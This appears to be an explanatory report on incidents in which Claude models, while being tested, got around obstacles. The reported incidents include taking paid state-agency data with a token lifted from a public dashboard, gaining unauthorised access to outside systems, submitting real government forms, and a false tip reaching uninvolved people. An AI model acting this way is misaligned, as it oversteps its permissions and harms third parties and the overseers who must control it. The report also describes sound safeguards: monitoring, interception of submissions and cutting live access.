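Bot Mutiny describes a case in which a state agency charged for its data, but Claude Mythos 5 got the data without paying by using a token taken from the agency's public dashboard. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. A benchmark that scores only the final result would give Claude full credit in this case, since it obtained the data it was sent to find.

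Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Unlike in ordinary evaluation awareness, the belief that nothing was real was false and came from the testers.

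The October report doesn't establish how common such behaviour is. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed, and that its review is still going on. But even one false tip shows that a harmless-looking test can reach people who never agreed to take part.

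A written instruction is a weak safeguard against a model taking real actions during a test. According to Fortune, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Testers could instead have the surrounding program intercept every submission and return a simulated confirmation, so that no form reaches a real website even if the model tries to submit one.

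Anthropic has gone further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, the monitoring blocked every case in the report, but kinds of action that nobody has seen yet are harder to catch. Until live access returns, those evaluations must use recorded or simulated replies.
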